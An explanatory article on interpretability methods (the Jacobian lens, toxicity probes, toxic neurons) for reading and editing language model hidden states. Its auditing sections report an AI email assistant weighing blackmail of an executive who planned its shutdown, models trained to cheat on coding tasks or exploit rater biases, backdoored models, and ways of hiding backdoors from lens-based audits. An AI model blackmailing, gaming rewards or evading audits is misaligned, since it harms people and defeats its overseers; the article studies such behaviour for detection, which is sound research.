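The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from a different question: if the hidden state changed very slightly, which words would the model become more likely to write? Suppose a researcher adds a tiny vector δ to the state h_l at position t. The later layers carry the change forward, and attention can spread it to later positions. The final state at position t' then changes by approximately

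(∂h_(L,t') / ∂h_(l,t)) δ

The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a d × d matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final state per unit of change in the j-th number of the earlier state.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the general effect of a direction with whatever the model happens to be doing in that context. To isolate the general effect, Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text, over every position t, and over every position t' from t onwards:

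J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t') / ∂h_(l,t)

They then use this matrix in place of all the remaining layers:

p_l = softmax(W_U Norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix I, the formula reduces to the logit lens. In this case, a small change to the middle state reaches the end of the model unchanged, on average.

In the three-word model, the later blocks turn h into h + (2, −1). The derivative with respect to h is the identity, because the constant disappears. The J-lens therefore decodes the middle state (1, 2) as "rude", while the tuned lens decodes it as "kind". If the middle layer has swapped its coordinates, the derivative is the swap matrix, and the J-lens correctly decodes the state as "kind". The J-lens corrects for the change of coordinates without adding what the later blocks usually contribute.

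The difference also matters when later blocks compute something new. Suppose the number x measures how strongly "spider" is present, and a later block adds 1 to a number y, which stands for "eight", whenever x is above 1. In the available texts, x is always 0 or 2. A trained linear map would learn that y is half of x, and would decode a state with x = 2 partly as "eight" before that block had run. The derivative of y is zero at both values, because a tiny change in x doesn't cross the threshold. The J-lens therefore decodes the state as "spider" without "eight". Real blocks are rarely this abrupt, so the J-lens won't separate the two as cleanly in practice.

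Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the advantage of derivatives in much the same way in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited responses. He adds that later positions also matter. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Michael Jordan" but may well come up later, so a lens based only on the next token is unlikely to show it. In the quantitative tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured gain comes from including future tokens.

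Computing the matrix takes one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt, and reading a state then takes one matrix multiplication. Even with only 10 prompts, the J-lens beat the other two lenses on tests where the intermediate steps were known. With the full set of prompts, it ranked those steps higher than the logit lens did in all six groups of test prompts. The margin was small for two-step factual questions and larger for arithmetic, poetry and text in several languages. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the model.

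### Replacing one word with another inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues call each row of W_U J_l a J-lens vector, a direction associated with one token. Researchers can use these vectors to change hidden states as well as read them. To replace "spider" with "ant", they express part of the state as a combination of the two words' vectors, swap the two coefficients, and leave the rest of the state unchanged. If the vectors were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a state of (3, 1, 5) would become (1, 3, 5).

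On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "6" instead of "8". Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test on 50 factual questions with an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new intermediate step in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

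The vector for "spider" might already contain some of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To test this, the team compared swapping the intermediate with swapping the answer at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier in the layers, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it computes the answer.

The model can also use the same vector to answer several different questions. In a demonstration from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The swap was less consistent in a wider test across countries, months, animals and numbers, where it produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when its strength was doubled. Countries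 worked best and numbers worst, and failures were more common when the original word was only weakly present in the readout. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them along directions that the J-lens doesn't find.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the hidden state has dimensions, so a combination of enough J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the "J-space" as the states that a small number of these vectors, usually up to 25, can form with positive weights. The J-space component of the hidden states explains at most 10% of their variation at any layer.

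Although the J-space component is much smaller than the rest of the representation, it accounts for most of the effect in the two-step questions. For 90 such questions, the team estimated each intermediate's representation without the lens, by averaging the hidden states from prompts that implied it. They then split this representation into its J-space component and the remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the team also held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values.

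### Information that is readable but unused, and the reverse

An experiment with Spanish text shows that the lens can read a concept in the hidden states even when the model's output does not depend on it. The team gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its hidden states while it read the question. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often for all of these tasks, so the team could not tell from its presence alone which answers depended on it.

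To continue text with lines of a fixed width, Claude must keep track of how many characters the current line contains. In eleven such passages, the J-lens showed almost no numbers while Claude continued the text, even though the lines broke in about the right places. Changing the count from the forties to the sixties along the J-lens directions did not affect the line breaks. When the team asked Claude for the length of the line, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same change altered the answer.

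Neither experiment involved toxic text, but a toxicity monitor could fail in both ways. An insult could appear in the readout without affecting the next sentence. A model could also continue an abusive comment thread in the same tone without any abusive word appearing in the readout, much as the tested model continued the Spanish passage without relying on "Spanish". The experiments don't show which kinds of toxic writing would lead to these failures.

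Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-lens content more broadly. At each position, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the hidden state's component along each of them across a band of layers. They spared tokens that the model was about to predict, to avoid simply blocking its answer. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell close to zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. The quality of summaries, translations and sonnets fell well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5.

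The intervention affected school-level maths problems much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because writing reduced the need to hold intermediate results in the hidden states. The intervention removed ten directions per position in some of the layers, and the model could still solve many problems in writing, so Anthropic's summary overstates the result when it describes the J-space as entirely deleted and the model as having lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". For toxicity, the closest comparison is the result on sentiment. If recognising abuse resembles recognising negative sentiment, a model may be able to do it without the directions that the J-lens finds.

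### Looking for concealed behaviour

The J-lens can show assessments that never appear in the model's output, which makes it attractive for auditing. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the readouts included "leverage" and "blackmail", along with "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs.

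The team then removed the J-lens directions for about 30 tokens related to tests and fiction. The model explicitly called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%). Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the good behaviour, but not the only one, since the model still refused in most runs. They chose the tokens from readouts on the same six prompts they used to measure the effect, so it isn't clear how well this list would work on other scenarios.

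They also examined models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, including one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. As this model began to respond to 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared near the top of its readouts, while a normal model showed almost none. Much of this signal was already present after the model had trained on documents describing such cheating but before it had practised cheating, so the words could partly reflect the subject of those documents. Practising cheating strengthened the signal, and later safety training weakened it without removing it.

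Another model had a hidden aim of getting high scores from the systems that rated its answers, including by exploiting their known biases. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 decoded tokens even on unrelated questions. Neither word appeared for a model without that aim, or when researchers used the logit lens on the model that had it. In both cases, the researchers knew what they had planted and could count the relevant words. An auditor who didn't know would have to notice those words among many others.

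A suspicious word in a readout can also reflect the prompt rather than a harmful answer. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the readout at a word in the user's sentence included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", which reflected the danger in the prompt. A word can even appear because the prompt forbids it. Instructions to ignore a concept made it show up more often than when the prompt didn't mention it, though less often than instructions to think about it. Similarly, in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the probability of forbidden words rose in the late layers even when the model went on to avoid them. If "idiot" appears in a readout, the model may be about to write it, but it may also be processing an insult from the user or an instruction to be polite.

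### What the lens cannot show

The J-lens returns single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, can appear only as the separate words "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the three words relate. This matters for toxic text, where "you", "stupid" and "not" could come from an insult or from a reassurance. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to build vectors for phrases, but they expect these can be improved. They also warn that some readouts make no sense to them, even in the layers where the lens usually works.

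In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. These layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or they may contain it in a form that the averaged Jacobian can't recover. To look for a change at this depth without the lens, the team fed the model blends of two country names, such as 60% of one embedding and 40% of the other. In the early layers, the hidden state changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them as the proportions changed. Something in the model seems to change at about the depth where the readouts become legible, but this doesn't rule out readable content in earlier layers.

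Anthropic's experiments used commercial models whose weights are not public. Nanda's team repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and Nanda found the main claims convincing. He is less sure that the finer details hold for other models. On some of the Qwen prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate result. A general "Frenchness" direction may therefore contribute to both "France" and "Paris" without two separate steps. He considers this explanation unlikely overall, partly because it does not easily explain the results on poetry and multi-step arithmetic.

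Nanda expects the J-lens to miss some important information and give many false positives, so he recommends it mainly as a source of hypotheses. He also expects errors in the vectors to matter more for interventions than for reading. If a J-lens vector only partly matches the direction the model uses, removing it leaves some of the concept in place. A stronger intervention to remove the rest also pushes further along the incorrect part of the vector. The same problem would arise when using these vectors to suppress toxicity.

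Dehaene and colleagues also debate whether the J-space resembles the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists associate with human consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues' claims about model behaviour do not depend on the answer.

### A test on models with planted backdoors

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested the method on a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-4B. They fine-tuned it to contain backdoors, hidden behaviours switched on by a particular trigger in the prompt. These included giving a fixed reply, working a certain topic into answers, complying with harmful requests and taking a negative view of one person. They wanted to find out whether a lens could reveal the behaviour to someone who didn't know the trigger.

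They applied the lenses to two differences between the original and fine-tuned models. One was the difference in weights, from which they extracted the directions that fine-tuning had changed most. The other was the average difference in hidden states on ordinary text. They decoded both into ranked tokens and looked for words that named the hidden behaviour. For a backdoor that made the model talk about whales, for example, a good readout would have "whale" near the top.

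They also tested a refinement called the J++-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey developed to reduce the noise in the averaged Jacobian. It sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight clusters of similar states, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and combines the eight averages:

J_l^(++) = w_(l,1) J_(l,1) + ... + w_(l,8) J_(l,8)

The method chooses the weights w so that the lens recovers known intermediate steps, such as "heart" when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. The method also calculates the Jacobians with a modified backward pass that limits the build-up of noise. Fitting the weights again requires some training on labelled examples, but there are only eight weights per layer, compared with millions of numbers in a tuned lens. Because the labelled examples have nothing to do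 with backdoors, the backdoor experiments are a reasonable independent test.

| Lens applied to the weight difference | Result across 12 settings |
|---|---|
| J-lens | Better typical rank within layers than the logit lens in 10, but rarely a better rank when all layers were combined |
| J++-lens | Better rank than the logit lens in all 12, with a relevant word among the first ten tokens in 11 |

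The J-lens gained little from combining the layers because it raised the same unrelated words in many of them. For differences in hidden states, both lenses helped with the fixed-reply and topic backdoors but not with the one that made the model comply with harmful requests. Harmful compliance may have no single word that names it, which is also true of much toxic behaviour.

The team then trained versions of the backdoored models to behave like the original on prompts without the trigger. The hidden states on ordinary text now contained little trace of the backdoor, and the J++-lens could not recover it. The readings from weight differences were mostly unaffected, but an attacker could defeat them by reordering the model's neurons, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

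Comparisons with control models exposed another weakness. The controls were trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one backdoored model, refusal words in the readout looked like a sign of the backdoor until the researchers compared it with the control. The lens can reveal what fine-tuning changed, but a word's high rank in the readout is not enough to distinguish a hidden behaviour from an ordinary effect of the training data. The researchers also had to choose the target words for scoring in advance, which a real auditor could not do.

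### Describing a hidden state in sentences

Some readouts avoid the single-token limit by having a language model describe the hidden state. Patchscopes, introduced in 2024, copies a state into a separate prompt designed to draw out its content, which the model then continues in ordinary text. In principle, the resulting description could distinguish an insult aimed at the user from a quotation of one, which a ranked list of words often can't do. Later methods add training. Some train a model to answer questions about a hidden state. Others train a natural-language autoencoder, which turns the state into a description and then tries to reconstruct the state from that description alone. A poor reconstruction means the description left out much of the information.

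Gurnee and colleagues note that these methods can express relationships that the J-lens cannot, but require much more computation and carry a greater risk of invented descriptions. The language model writing the description can fill gaps with whatever sounds plausible. If it describes a state as "contempt for the person being addressed", the contempt may be in the state, or the describing model may have guessed it from a few hostile words. As with the lenses, a researcher can check by changing the state in a way that should remove the contempt, then seeing whether both the description and the output of the model being studied change.

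## Training probes to find toxicity in each layer

The lenses decode a hidden state into words, so they can miss toxic text that contains no offensive word. To avoid this problem, researchers score a set of texts for toxicity and train a small model, called a probe, to predict the scores from the hidden states. If the probe predicts well on new texts, the hidden states contain information related to toxicity. Identifying that information is harder, because a probe that has only learned to spot swear words can also predict toxicity scores quite well.

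### How a linear probe works

Most toxicity probes are linear. To train one for layer l, a researcher runs the language model on each text, saves the hidden state of every token after that layer, and averages these states into a single vector h. The probe predicts the text's toxicity score as

t̂ = w · h + b

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probe's predictions are close to the scores from a classifier such as the Perspective API. The language model doesn't change. The researcher then tests the probe on texts left out of training, and repeats the procedure for every layer.

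Suppose a text has two tokens, with hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 0). Their average is (2, 1). A probe with weights (0.18, 0.24) and b = 0 predicts a toxicity of 0.18 × 2 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.6. These weights are 0.3 times (0.6, 0.8), the toxic direction in the earlier two-dimensional example, so the prediction is 0.3 times the average's projection onto that direction. Training a linear probe therefore also produces a candidate toxic direction for later interventions.

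The direction a probe learns can differ a lot between layers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) compares probes from different layers of Llama-3.1-8B by the cosine of the angle between their weights, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Neighbouring layers had moderately similar directions, but most pairs of layers had a cosine below 0.5. A probe trained on layer 5 may be of little use at layer 25, even if both layers encode toxicity.

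Methods for training probes differ in which tokens' representations they average and what the probes predict. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) has the model answer toxic comments in up to 64 tokens and averages the representations of only the answer's tokens at each of 34 layers. Its probes use logistic regression to predict whether an answer is toxic or non-toxic. An open classifier labels an answer toxic if the answer scores at least 0.5.

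Researchers usually evaluate probes that predict a score by the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual scores. It is 1 when the two rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It doesn't depend on scale, so predictions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for texts that score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 have a correlation of 1.

### Separating the probe's work from the model's

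A flexible enough probe can learn almost any task from hidden states that preserve the input, because it can do the work itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this, using probes that label words as nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept in every sentence. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

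selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

On hidden states from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8% right, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real labels, but the second probe's accuracy on random labels shows that it could have memorised much of its answer.

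*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this control is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. The paper proposes a different baseline, called a control function. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compared the two criteria on English, French and Spanish and found that they mostly favoured the same probes. A 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still presents selectivity as the answer to this problem.

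In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure both how accurate a probe becomes and how much effort it needs. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. In the version that is easiest to compute, Alice sends the first batch of labels without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that batch, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. Compression is the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the number needed with it.

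Suppose Alice has to send labels for 100 texts, each toxic or not. Without a probe, this takes 100 bits. With a probe, she first sends 10 labels using 10 bits. A probe trained on those gives the correct label a probability of 0.71 for each of the next 30 texts, so their labels take about half a bit each, or 15 bits. After retraining, the probability rises to 0.84 for the last 60 texts, whose labels take about a quarter of a bit each, or another 15 bits. The total is 40 bits instead of 100, a compression of 2.5. A probe that needed many more examples to reach the same final accuracy would have a lower compression.

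Measuring how well a probe compresses the labels can show when its accuracy is misleading. On ELMo's first-stage word representations, which don't yet include context, Voita and Titov's probe scored higher on Hewitt and Liang's random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But sending the random labels took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones.

A probe can pass both checks and still rely on a shortcut, if the shortcut works throughout the dataset. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found this in probes trained to detect malicious requests from the final hidden state of each prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on one pair of harmless and malicious datasets was 99.5% accurate on held-out prompts from the same pair, but recognised only 29.0% and 41.7% of the malicious prompts in two new datasets. Classifiers that only counted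 words and short phrases were usually more than 95% accurate on the familiar data.

The team then rewrote malicious prompts to be harmless while keeping their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A Llama probe trained on the original prompts recognized only 20.6% of these versions as harmless. When the team also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had apparently learned how the questions in that dataset were worded. Individual words also caused errors, with the probes flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process" as malicious.

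Taking toxic and non-toxic texts from the same source, as RealToxicityPrompts does, reduces the first problem for toxicity probes. The second problem remains, because swear words are a good cue for toxicity in most of that dataset.

### Six kinds of toxicity in more than 20 models

The largest study of toxicity probes is *Aligned Probing*, in which Waldis and colleagues compare what a model's hidden states contain with what it writes. They examined more than 20 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mostly from the OLMo, Llama and Mistral families, counting versions of the same model, such as OLMo training checkpoints, separately. They reduced RealToxicityPrompts to about 22,000 prompts and checked that the distribution of toxicity scores did not change significantly. Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, and the Perspective API scored them for general toxicity and five narrower kinds,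 such as profanity and threats.

Some of these kinds of toxicity depend on single words and others on context. To measure this, Waldis and colleagues scored each prompt and then each of its words alone:

word sensitivity = score of the most toxic word − score of the whole prompt

If a prompt scores 0.6 for profanity and its worst word scores 0.9 alone, the word sensitivity is 0.3, because the rest of the prompt lowers the score. The value is negative when the whole prompt scores higher than any of its words, as in a threat where each word may be harmless alone. On average, word sensitivity was positive for general toxicity, profanity and sexually explicit language, but around zero or negative for insults, identity attacks and threats.

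The models' text scored higher for the kinds of toxicity that depend on particular words. Across the six pre-trained models in the main analysis, toxic prompts led to an expected maximum toxicity (EMT) of 0.67 for sexually explicit language and 0.63 for profanity, compared with 0.54 for threats. Averaged over all six kinds of toxicity, EMT was 0.61 for toxic prompts and 0.25 for non-toxic ones.

Waldis and colleagues also conclude that the models amplify toxicity more than people do, because the EMT on toxic prompts was 0.27 higher than the average score of the original human continuations. This comparison is biased against the models because EMT takes the most toxic of 25 continuations, while each prompt has only one human continuation. A person who wrote 25 continuations would probably also have a higher maximum than average. A fairer test would compare one model continuation with the one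 human continuation for each prompt.

### Where the probes found toxicity

Waldis and colleagues trained linear probes in four set-ups, which differ in whose hidden states the probe receives and whose toxicity it predicts. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer, averaged over the six models and six kinds of toxicity.

| Set-up | Hidden states averaged over | What the probe predicts | Peak correlation |
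|---|---|---|---|
| Input | the prompt | toxicity of the prompt | 0.83 |
| Forward | the continuation | toxicity of the prompt | 0.73 |
| Output | the continuation | toxicity of the continuation | 0.72 |
| Backward | the prompt | EMT of the model's continuations | 0.67 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a linear prediction accounts for, so the Input probes account for about 69% of the variation in prompt toxicity and the Backward probes for about 45% of the variation in EMT.

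Backward is the set-up closest to an early warning, because the prompt's hidden states exist before the model writes anything. But toxic prompts tend to produce toxic continuations, so a Backward probe could do fairly well just by detecting that the prompt is toxic. A developer would want to know how much the probe adds to scoring the prompt with a classifier. The correlation between prompt toxicity and EMT was 0.27 among toxic prompts and 0.40 among non-toxic ones. It is probably higher across all prompts, since the two groups' average EMTs are so far apart, and that combined correlation is the right comparison for 0.67.

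The Forward result means that the continuation's hidden states still contain information about the prompt's toxicity. Waldis and colleagues explain that attention gradually carries this information over from the prompt. The probes' results support this, because they needed six layers to exceed a correlation of 0.60. Toxic prompts might also lead to recognisable topics or styles in the continuation, but those cues would be available from its words almost immediately.

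The correlations peaked in the first third of the layers, fell gradually through the middle third and kept falling after that. The results also became less consistent in later layers. Waldis and colleagues trained 20 probes for each case, using different random seeds and data splits, and the correlations varied between probes by about 0.006 at layer 1 and 0.038 at layer 23.

Different kinds of toxicity also peaked at different layers. Those that depend on words peaked earliest, while identity attacks peaked around layer 7. Threats were among the hardest for the probes to predict. Waldis and colleagues think this is because threats depend on context, which fits earlier findings that models encode properties of words more strongly than properties of longer passages. Threats are also rare in the dataset, with an average score of 0.04 compared with 0.19 for general toxicity, so the probes had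 fewer clear examples to learn from.

Waldis and colleagues suggest that the lower layers compute a rich representation of toxicity and the upper layers turn it into text, losing some information. Researchers using other methods have found toxicity at other depths, including in the upper layers when they decode it into vocabulary tokens. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) reports strong toxicity-related differences in the first five MLP blocks of Qwen-2.5, but also finds that the location varies between models.

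The early peak could partly reflect how easily a probe can identify individual words. Hewitt and Liang encountered this problem when comparing two layers of ELMo. Their linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). They suggest that the first layer preserves word identity better, which helps the probe even if the layer represents grammar no better. The same could happen with toxicity, especially the kinds that depend on single words.

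Waldis and colleagues checked their probes for selectivity and compression. For selectivity, they shuffled the toxicity scores between texts and retrained the probes. The correlations were far lower than with the real scores, so the probes had not simply fitted noise. But this check is easier to pass than Hewitt and Liang's, in which a word keeps its random label everywhere, so memorising words helps on new sentences. Memorising shuffled text scores doesn't help on new texts, so even a very flexible probe should get a correlation near zero. The check therefore can't show how much the probes' results in the early layers depend on word identity. A check closer to Hewitt and Liang's would give each word a random "toxicity" and score each text by its highest-scoring word.

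Compression was also highest in the early layers, which supports the early peak and suggests that toxicity scores are easiest to learn from those layers. But this result also doesn't settle whether the probes are just recognizing particular words, because a probe can learn a short list of swear words from relatively few examples.

### Stronger encoding, with more toxicity and with less

Waldis and colleagues next compared the probes' correlations, which they treat as a measure of how strongly a model encodes toxicity, with the toxicity of the model's output. Across the six kinds of toxicity, stronger encoding correlated with more toxic output, by up to 0.81 for Input, 0.77 for Forward and Output, and 0.69 for Backward. Across models, however, those that encoded the prompt's toxicity more strongly wrote less toxic text, and this correlation was strongest for Forward on toxic prompts, at −0.89.

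Both can be true, because one comparison is between kinds of toxicity and the other between models. Here is an invented example with two models and two kinds:

| | Encoding of prompt toxicity | EMT |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, profanity | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Model A, threats | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Model B, profanity | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Model B, threats | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Each model encodes profanity more strongly than threats and also produces more of it. But model B encodes both more strongly than model A and produces less of each.

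The pattern across kinds of toxicity plausibly arises because some kinds depend more on particular words than others. A swear word is easy for a probe to find in the hidden states, for the model to repeat and for the Perspective API to detect. If so, stronger encoding and more toxic output would occur together without either causing the other.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, probably explains much of the pattern across models. On toxic prompts, the six pre-trained models in the study had EMTs between 0.58 and 0.63, while their instruction-tuned versions had EMTs between 0.21 and 0.42. Since the pre-trained models hardly differ from one another, the correlation mainly reflects the difference between the two groups and the differences among the tuned models.

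Instruction tuning also made the prompt's toxicity easier to decode and the output's toxicity harder to decode, particularly in the upper layers. Consistent with this, in the Backward set-up, the models whose prompt states best predicted EMT tended to be more toxic, with a correlation of 0.71 on toxic prompts. But instruction tuning changes many other things, including the kinds of answer a model prefers, so it could have increased the encoding of prompt toxicity and reduced output toxicity independently.

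Tuned models were less toxic partly because they often write harmless stock phrases such as "as a helpful assistant". When Waldis and colleagues removed continuations containing frequent phrases like this, toxicity rose slightly but stayed below that of the pre-trained models.

### Testing for a causal effect by skipping layers

Waldis and colleagues tested whether encoding the prompt's toxicity makes a model less toxic. They used layers 2 to 10 of the pre-trained OLMo model, where toxicity was particularly easy to decode with their probes. They skipped one of these layers at a time, so that it added nothing to the residual stream, and measured the toxicity of the model's continuations.

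Skipping a layer usually made the output more toxic. EMT rose by 2.0 points on average, apparently on a scale of 0 to 100, and by 6.2 points for layer 7, which strongly encoded the prompt's toxicity in both the prompt and the continuation. Profanity increased the most of any kind of toxicity, by 16.0 points, while threats changed little. Waldis and colleagues conclude that information about the prompt's toxicity causes the model to write less toxic text.

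The experiment is good evidence that some of these layers reduce toxicity in OLMo's output, but much weaker evidence that they do so by encoding the prompt's toxicity. Skipping layer 7 removes everything its attention and MLP blocks would have added, including information about grammar and topic, while any information about toxicity from layers 1 to 6 stays in the residual stream. Waldis and colleagues' explanation predicts that skipping a layer would make the prompt's toxicity harder to decode, but they don't report whether it did.

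They also don't report perplexity for the altered model. A model that has lost a layer may write less coherent text, and with 25 attempts per prompt, such text could contain a stray swear word more often. This might also explain why profanity rose more than threats, which require several words in the right order. They also didn't test skipping layers where toxicity is weakly encoded, such as layer 20. If that had raised toxicity just as much, the effect would not be linked to how strongly a layer encodes toxicity. A more precise test would remove only the direction found by the probe, compare the effect with that of removing a random direction, and check perplexity in both cases.

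In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) removed smaller pieces of a model to study cases where it detects toxicity without writing it. For example, after a harassment report quotes an abusive message, the model may simply predict that the platform "removed" it. They replaced the MLP blocks of two small open models with approximations built from sparse features, each active on only a few inputs, then traced which features raised a toxicity probe's score and which raised the next token's logit. A small set of features accounted for much of the probe's score.

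In Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that mattered only for the probe lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the top next token. Removing those that mattered only for the next token changed that token on every prompt but barely lowered the probe's score, to 101.8. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern. Palit and colleagues conclude that a model uses separable mechanisms to represent a concept and to produce its output.

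This result is partly due to how the features were selected. The first set excluded any feature that the tracing had linked to the next token, so removing the set was unlikely to change that token. Many other features affected both the probe's score and the next token. In Gemma, removing these lowered the score to 36.5 and changed the next token on 38% of prompts. The experiment also checked only one next token per prompt, and a model could keep that token but still write a more or less toxic continuation. Even so, the experiment shows that a probe's score can fall by more than half with no immediate effect on the output, so a developer who used the score to judge whether an intervention had worked could be badly misled.

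### Compressed models, reworded prompts and early checkpoints

Waldis and colleagues also tested how stable their results were when the model or the prompt changed. They compared OLMo at full precision with versions at half precision and at four bits per weight. Storing weights with fewer bits, called quantisation, lets a model fit on cheaper hardware. For each kind of toxicity, the compressed versions' EMT was within 0.01 of the full model's, and the probe results barely changed. For this model at least, researchers can run such experiments on compressed versions.

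To test the effect of wording, the researchers asked six instruction-tuned models to complete each text using four phrasings of the instruction. The phrasings were very similar, and two of the four are identical in the paper's list. Even so, the toxicity of Llama-3.1-Instruct's output on toxic prompts varied by as much as 0.09 for one kind of toxicity, though most of the other models varied by 0.03 or less. The Input probes' correlations changed by only about 0.001 and the Output probes' by about 0.02. The Input probes' stability is unsurprising, since the toxic text was the same each time, but it means that a probe on the prompt can give nearly the same reading when the model's behaviour differs.

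These patterns appear early in OLMo's training. Averaged over the six kinds of toxicity, EMT on toxic prompts was 0.50 at the earliest checkpoint, 0.57 after 100,000 training steps and 0.58 at the end, more than 400,000 steps later. The encoding of toxicity was also close to its final strength by 100,000 steps. After that, the main change was closer agreement between probes trained on different splits of the data.

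### Models trained to be less toxic

In another of the paper's case studies, Waldis and colleagues compared three models before and after other researchers had detoxified them with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO fine-tunes a model on pairs of texts to make it favour the preferred text over the rejected one.

| Model | EMT on toxic prompts, before and after DPO | EMT on non-toxic prompts, before and after DPO |
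|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.63, 0.33 | 0.25, 0.12 |
| Llama-3 | 0.63, 0.29 | 0.25, 0.09 |
| Aya-23 | 0.37, 0.18 | 0.14, 0.05 |

DPO roughly halved the toxicity on toxic prompts. Ordinary instruction tuning had a comparable effect. The chat version of Llama-2 had an EMT of 0.21, lower than the detoxified version, while the instruction-tuned Llama-3 had an EMT of 0.38, higher than its detoxified version.

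Instruction tuning had made the toxicity of prompts easier to decode from the hidden states. After DPO, however, the probes did worse in all four set-ups and at every depth, with the largest losses in the upper layers. The DPO models had therefore become less toxic while encoding less about the toxicity of their prompts. This is the opposite of what Waldis and colleagues found across models, and it counts against a general rule that models write less toxic text when they encode more about toxic input.

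After DPO, probes also did worse at predicting the number of words in the prompt, which has nothing to do with toxicity. Waldis and colleagues infer that DPO alters much more than its target, and recommend testing which other abilities a detoxified model has lost. Because the losses are concentrated in the upper layers, they also suggest that the change is superficial, which could explain why others have found detoxification easy to reverse. The probes can't confirm this, because a lower correlation may mean that information has disappeared or only that a linear probe can no longer read it. Finding out which requires looking at the weights that DPO changed.

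## Toxic neurons, and what preference training does to them

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined GPT-2's weights to find out how direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes a model less toxic. They identified neurons that promote toxic words, and found that DPO left the weights of these neurons almost unchanged while making the model much less toxic. They concluded that DPO stops these neurons from activating. A later study tested four models and found that this accounts for only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity. It attributed the rest to small changes across a large share of each model's neurons.

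### How a neuron promotes words

The output of an MLP block is a sum with one term per neuron:

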